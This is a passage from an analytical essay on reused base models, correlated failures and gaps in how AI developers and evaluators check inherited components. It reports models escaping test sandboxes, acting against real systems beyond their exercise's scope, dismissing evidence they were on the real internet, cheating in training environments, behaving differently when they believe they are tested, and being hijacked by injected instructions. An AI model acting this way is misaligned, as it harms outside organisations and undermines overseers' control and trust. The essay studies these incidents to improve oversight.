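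Flaws are harder to fix in copied code than in a shared library. If ten projects use the same library, its maintainers can fix a flaw once and each project only has to update. If they have copied the code instead, each project must learn about the flaw and repair its own copy. FreeBSD's copy went unrepaired for 17 years, although MIT had already fixed the same code.

### One flaw in many products

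Reuse can make many products fail for the same reason at the same time, which engineers call correlated failure. Suppose 100 products each have a 1 per cent chance of containing a certain serious flaw. If their developers build them separately, an average of one will have the flaw, and the chance that ten or more have it is about one in 13 million. If all 100 are built on one base model and have the flaw exactly when that model does, the average is still one, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 have it.

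Simultaneous failures from a shared flaw can do more damage than the same number of separate failures, because customers cannot switch to a working alternative and everyone needs the same experts at once. CrowdStrike's 2024 update caused this kind of failure on Windows computers. AI products built on the same model differ more than copies of one program do, because developers fine-tune the model differently and add their own safeguards. A flaw in the base model might therefore be strong in some products, weak in others and absent from the rest.

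Correlated errors also make backups less reliable. A company might use one AI model to check another's work. If each independently misses a certain kind of error 1 per cent of the time, both will miss it once in 10,000 cases. If they inherited the same flaw, both could miss it once in 100. Ariane 5 lost both its guidance units because they had inherited the same software flaw.

Several well-known companies already depend on models from one laboratory, Moonshot. Cursor's Composer 2 is built on one of them. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Harvey built a model for lawyers on another, Kimi K3, and Quartz (2026) reports that DoorDash gave lower-level AI work to Kimi K2.6. These are different versions, so a flaw in one need not exist in the others, though models from one laboratory may well share data and training methods.

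Weaknesses in base models can be large. GovConExec reports that in a US government test, agents running on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as American systems to be hijacked by malicious instructions. However, the testers examined the models themselves, not finished products, whose developers may have added protection.

The House committees treat these risks mainly as a matter of Chinese influence and recommend, among other things, developing American open models. That might deal with flaws planted by a hostile government, but it would not reduce correlated failure if most companies then moved to the same American model.

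### Wide use and shared repairs

Wide use of a component also helps people find its flaws. Suppose a certain kind of question makes a model fail, and customers ask it once in a million interactions. An assistant with 80,000 interactions a day would receive that question about every 12 days, while one with 100 a day would receive it about every 27 years. If the company running the busier assistant recognises the failure and reports it, the other company learns of a flaw it would probably not have found alone. Wide use would not help people find a backdoor triggered by a phrase no customer would type.

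Open weights also make it easier to search deliberately for flaws, because any researcher can download the model and test it. An hour spent finding a flaw in a base model could protect every product built on it. The work is therefore worth far more to all the model's users together than to any one of them, which leaves it unclear who should do it.

Flaws are harder to repair in models that customers have downloaded. When a company runs a model on its own servers and sells access, it can correct the model once for every customer. When customers have downloaded the weights, each must install the corrected version, and those who fine-tuned the old one will usually have to repeat that work and test the result. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could switch most other uses to another model almost immediately.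 That suggests the problem would last months rather than the years the chairmen fear, at least for a company with DoorDash's engineers.

Developers also need to know whether a flaw affects them. Cursor's customers could not have known that a warning about Moonshot's model applied to Composer 2 until somebody identified that model as its base. The committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in each product. It would serve the same purpose as the list of users that could have been used to warn two space missions about a fault in flight software they had copied.

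## Does AI development show the same pattern of review?

A bill of materials helps only if someone checks the parts it lists. The engineering record suggests four testable predictions about how well AI developers will check those parts. In the table, an evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model, and a deployer is whoever puts the model to use.

| Prediction | Engineering case behind it | What would count against it |
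|---|---|---|
| Review follows new capabilities | Rules that select "critical" or "novel" technology | Developers routinely recheck old data, code and training tasks |
| A predecessor's clean record stands in for tests | H3's exciter | New models get the full set of tests whatever they are based on |
| Boundaries between model maker, evaluator and deployer lack owners | Mars Climate Orbiter | Somebody has the job of checking each boundary |
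| Failures begin where an old assumption meets a new use | Ariane 5 | Most failures begin in new parts, or in old parts used as before |

Much of the recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which in 2026 published detailed accounts of its own mistakes. Other companies may do better or worse.

### Attention goes to new capabilities

Data is often the oldest part of an AI system. Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who built AI for high-stakes uses such as health and conservation in India, the United States and several African countries. Their paper's title comes from the complaint that everyone wants to do the model work and not the data work. Of those interviewed, 92 per cent had experienced a "data cascade", in which a problem with data causes further trouble later. The interviews support the claim that people undervalue data work, but they don't show how many hours anyone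 spent checking data.

AI companies' safety rules also focus on new capabilities. Under a policy that Anthropic adopted in October 2024 and has since rewritten, a new model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model met this test if its effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods) had increased fourfold, or if it had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Because the rule compared each model with the last one assessed in full, small changes could not add up indefinitely without review, whereas with medical devices they can.

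More recent risk assessments also focus on the most capable models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether its models might do serious harm by acting in ways nobody intended. That assessment concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2, and covers Anthropic's other models in about a page. This is defensible, since a more capable model can usually do more damage.

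METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the assessment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, the low rating might not hold for new releases, which could be more capable.

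The reviewers call their own review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They say that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed during Anthropic's review of their work.

The clearest example of attention following capability is a security campaign that Anthropic began in April 2026, after its models had become much better at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. The company also retired old infrastructure configurations, so the campaign did cover some inherited components. But Anthropic says it missed evaluations, especially those run by other companies.

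Anthropic did recheck one large set of existing components. In reinforcement learning, its models attempt tasks in artificial "environments" that score the results. If a task is broken or its scoring is careless, a model may learn to cheat. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, so it paused changes to them for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments it was training on, for problems including cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It put them back into use only after fixing them.

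This is the best evidence against the first prediction, because Anthropic stopped adding new material in order to examine what it already had. However, it does not give the environments' ages, and many may have been recent. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

The evidence supports the first prediction as a description of where attention goes. It is still unknown whether old components get less review than their risk warrants, because nobody has published a comparison of hours spent on review with flaws found.

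### How an earlier model's record is used

Developers who download a model often have little besides its published record to judge it by. Jiang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people who reused models from Hugging Face. They wanted to know where a model came from and whether they could reproduce its results, but this information was often missing. Some also found that a model performed worse than its description claimed. These complaints resemble those about heritage hardware with incomplete qualification records, but the sample is too small to show how common the problems were, and the study predates most of today's AI agents.

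The companies that make the models know much more about them, but they still use earlier models as evidence about later ones. In 2025 Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low. According to METR (2025), Anthropic argued that this judgement also applied to future models within a stated scope. METR listed similarity to earlier generations among the evidence, along with tests of the models themselves and observations of their behaviour in use.

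Anthropic's August report contains a similar mixture. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that its newest models are very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned without anyone knowing:

- Experience with its earlier models suggests that this is unlikely.
- So does experience with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong.
- The training these particular models received probably did not cause it.
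- The company assessed the new models directly and did not find it.

The first reason relies on a clean record, which cannot support much confidence by itself. Suppose a company had made ten models and none had been severely misaligned. Given no other information, the rule used earlier for runs of successes would give a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh would be severely misaligned. That estimate also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, but Anthropic itself says that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow.

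The other three reasons strengthen the case, but how much depends on whether they could all be wrong together. The company's evidence that its earlier models were sound comes partly from assessments much like those it uses on the new ones. If both sets of assessments miss the same kind of flaw, the earlier models' clean record adds almost nothing to the direct assessment, just as one AI model is a poor check on another that inherited the same flaw.

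Incidents in 2026 exposed gaps in the assessments. After several models acted against real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It had already seen and published milder forms of the same behaviour, so it knew about the problem but not how serious it could be. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised its risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August because of such incidents. Testing reduced trust in the models, whereas a rocket part can remain trusted until it fails in flight.

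Anthropic sometimes applies an argument to weaker models without examining each one. In February 2026 it argued that automated research by "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model" posed very little risk of catastrophe. Including the weaker models is sensible if the danger depends only on capability, since a model must be able to do the research to cause the harm. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, even for the model it had examined.

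The rule also requires people to agree on how capable a model is. In August, Anthropic judged that its models had not yet reached the level at which automated research would become a concern. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

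The evidence for the second prediction is mixed. Anthropic uses earlier models' records to supplement tests of new ones, and nothing it has published suggests it skips those tests altogether. European rules come closer to letting one model's record replace tests of another.

### Equivalence in European law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it normally have to let independent outsiders evaluate their most powerful models. They can skip this evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks they have already found acceptable.

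Under the code's conditions, the company must know the reference model well and must not expect the new model to create materially different dangers. The new model must score no higher than the reference on quick, up-to-date tests of relevant capabilities, apart from negligible differences. It must also have no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

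These conditions are stricter than those for a medical device cleared by comparison. The reference model should normally have been through the full assessment itself, which makes it harder for small changes to accumulate along a chain of comparisons. The weak point is the word "known", because two models can have the same test scores and still behave differently in a situation neither has encountered. Outside evaluators are among the people most likely to discover such differences. The exemption is still reasonable for a small update to a well-studied model, especially because qualified evaluators are few.

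Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a model provider's duties when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Even then, the duties cover only the modification.

An example with invented numbers shows how high that threshold is. Suppose the travel company from the previous section downloads a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Computation rises roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so reaching the threshold would take about 5 trillion more tokens of training. If the company's past conversations contain 5 million tokens, they provide one millionth of that amount.

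The rule spares small companies from paperwork they could not manage, and other parts of the AI Act may still apply to their products. But computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. The House committees described cheap modifications that removed most of a Chinese model's refusals. A change like that could affect risk far more than extensive, expensive training in Finnish grammar. Below the threshold, the original provider is responsible for the model it released and the downstream developer for its product, but neither necessarily has to test whether the original model's safeguards still work in the modified version.

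### Who checked the test environment?

The best-documented boundary failure in AI happened between a model maker and an evaluator. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model must find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. These tests run without the safeguards used in the public versions because they are meant to measure what the model can do. Another company, Irregular, built some of the exercises.

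Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models' instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But it was connected to the internet, and in a few runs models acted against real systems belonging to other organisations. Anthropic blamed "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and said neither company knew about the open connection until July.

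Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* agrees that access was left on unintentionally. The two companies' accounts allow a fairly clear division of the work, except for the check that mattered most:

| Task | Who had it |
|---|---|
| Building the simulated network | Irregular |
| Choosing the fictional target's name | Irregular, which missed a real website with the same name |
| Telling the model that it had no internet access | Anthropic |
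| Confirming that this was true | Neither account names anyone |
| Watching what the models did | Both could have reviewed the records more thoroughly |

The two companies therefore shared responsibility. Irregular unintentionally left a connection open in the environment it ran, and Anthropic told its models something about that environment without verifying it. Neither company has explained the misunderstanding. Anthropic might have asked for a closed network and not received one, or each company might have thought the other was controlling access. Anthropic has said it is approaching the repairs as if it were solely responsible.

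Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. The companies may be counting different things, since Irregular mostly discusses the case with the duplicated name.

The error resembles the wrong units on Mars Climate Orbiter, in that each company could do its own part competently while a fact that both relied on was false. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real systems, so somebody who read 1,000 of those records at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. But a single attempt to open an outside website from inside the environment would probably have revealed the connection at once.

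Later searches found one more such run, from January 2026, also in an exercise built by Irregular. The connection problem had therefore existed for about six months before anyone noticed it. During that time, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

Time pressure may have contributed. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which typically involves thousands of simulations or more. The models' task in these exercises is to attack, so ordinary monitoring software also raises alarms about legitimate behaviour. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

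An evaluator with several large clients learns more than one with a single client, but an assumption it doesn't check can also lead to the same mistake at all of those companies. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular ran the environments involved in disclosures by Anthropic and Meta and in one of OpenAI's.

Anthropic now requires outside testers of models without full safeguards to follow rules that assign responsibility for this boundary. Testers must verify the environment's isolation before every evaluation, check that the task can be solved, and monitor each run in real time. Instructions should also say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the first remains a valid instruction even if a misconfigured network makes the second false.

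The evidence **supports** the third prediction at the boundary between model maker and evaluator, though most of it comes from one set of related incidents. The prediction is largely **untested** for deployers. Cursor's customers did not know which model the product was built on, which suggests a gap, but no one seems to have counted how often a model maker and a deployer both fail to do the same check.

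### Old assumptions and more capable models

When models could do little outside a test exercise, it was reasonable to assume that a range full of fictional companies was harmless because nothing in it was real. Anthropic began testing its models' hacking skills in February 2025 with a set of 40 exercises, and concluded in July 2026 that it had to change how it judged the dangers of such ranges. The containment rules had hardly been needed before, so their record was little evidence of whether they would work.

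A separate case at OpenAI fits the prediction more closely. In July 2026, its models escaped from an isolated test environment by using a weakness in the software that contained them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports, from OpenAI's disclosure, that the weakness was not new. Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. People could have taken those failures as evidence that the environment was secure, but they showed only that those models could not get out or did not try hard enough. The flaw stayed latent until a change in conditions, in this case a more capable model, exposed it.

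But old assumptions do not explain everything that went wrong. In July Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but it withdrew that explanation in September after a longer investigation. It now thinks that the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks and tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers replayed parts of one test and made it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, its behaviour changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

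Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Both explanations can be true, just as the Ariane 5 failure required both a number that overflowed and a rule that shut the guidance units down. But the emphasis matters, because blaming the connection makes the model look better. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts a critic's complaint that the company had told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, and later retreated from this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

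A test by the UK AI Security Institute is a useful comparison because nobody misunderstood the network connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, which was its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The immediate problem was the new model's behaviour, which a document naming the owner of the connection would not have changed. One could also call giving models internet access another old practice that a new model had made unsafe, and the institute has since dropped it.

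Evidence from outside the large laboratories also points to old assumptions as a source of failure. In the interviews by Sambasivan and colleagues, the most common kind of data cascade began when a system trained on clean data was used in the messier physical world. Like the security tests, these interviews provide reports of failures without a matching count of old assumptions that held.

Anthropic's largest search has a similar limitation. It covered roughly 481 million records of work by the company's models and found no further incidents of comparable severity. But it looked for signs of internet access, so it could not show how many failures began in some other way.

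The evidence for the fourth prediction is therefore **mixed**. Old assumptions about containment contributed to several serious incidents, but so did flaws in new models, and no study shows which is the more common source of failure.

### Retesting, updates and the missing envelope

Inherited flaws should be easier to catch in AI models than in rocket parts. H3's engineers adopted an exciter whose basic design they had not reassessed since before H-II. AI companies, by contrast, test each important new model again, and Irregular usually runs its exercises on an older model too, for comparison. Testers therefore get repeated chances to notice a behaviour passed down from an earlier version.

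Testing a new model reveals a behaviour only if the tests cover it, and companies reuse tests as well as models. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its intended limits, so any number of new models could have passed the existing tests without anyone learning how they behaved in that situation.

Companies can also correct a model more easily than a spacecraft. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed signs of cheating while training Claude Mythos Preview, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. After the security incidents, it added a simulation of the most worrying one to its tests. This let it repeat the incident many times with different models, whereas a rocket programme could not repeat a failed flight that often with different parts. In the simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took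 a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models.

Wide use also provides evidence, since millions of people try a model in ways its makers would not have thought of. But the public versions have safeguards that the test versions lack, so a long clean record in public use is little evidence of how the same model will behave without them, just as Ariane 4's flights provided no evidence about Ariane 5's trajectory.

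These advantages are weaker because a model's operating envelope is hard to state. The extension reel's maker could state its limits by printing two currents on a label, but a language model accepts almost any text, and small differences in wording can change what it does. Anthropic says that designing tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem.

Models may also behave differently when they think they are being tested, whereas a cable heats up the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. In Anthropic's simulation, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. On a real network, they might have been more careful, or they might have wrongly reached the same conclusion. The 30 per cent figure could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to real use.

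The setup around a model is much easier to describe than the model itself. Someone can write down whether a test environment has internet access, which targets are in scope and which names are supposed to be fictional, then check each item before a run. The company Irregular plans to document such assumptions with its customers and recheck them regularly, partly because someone may register a real website under an invented name after the exercise is built.
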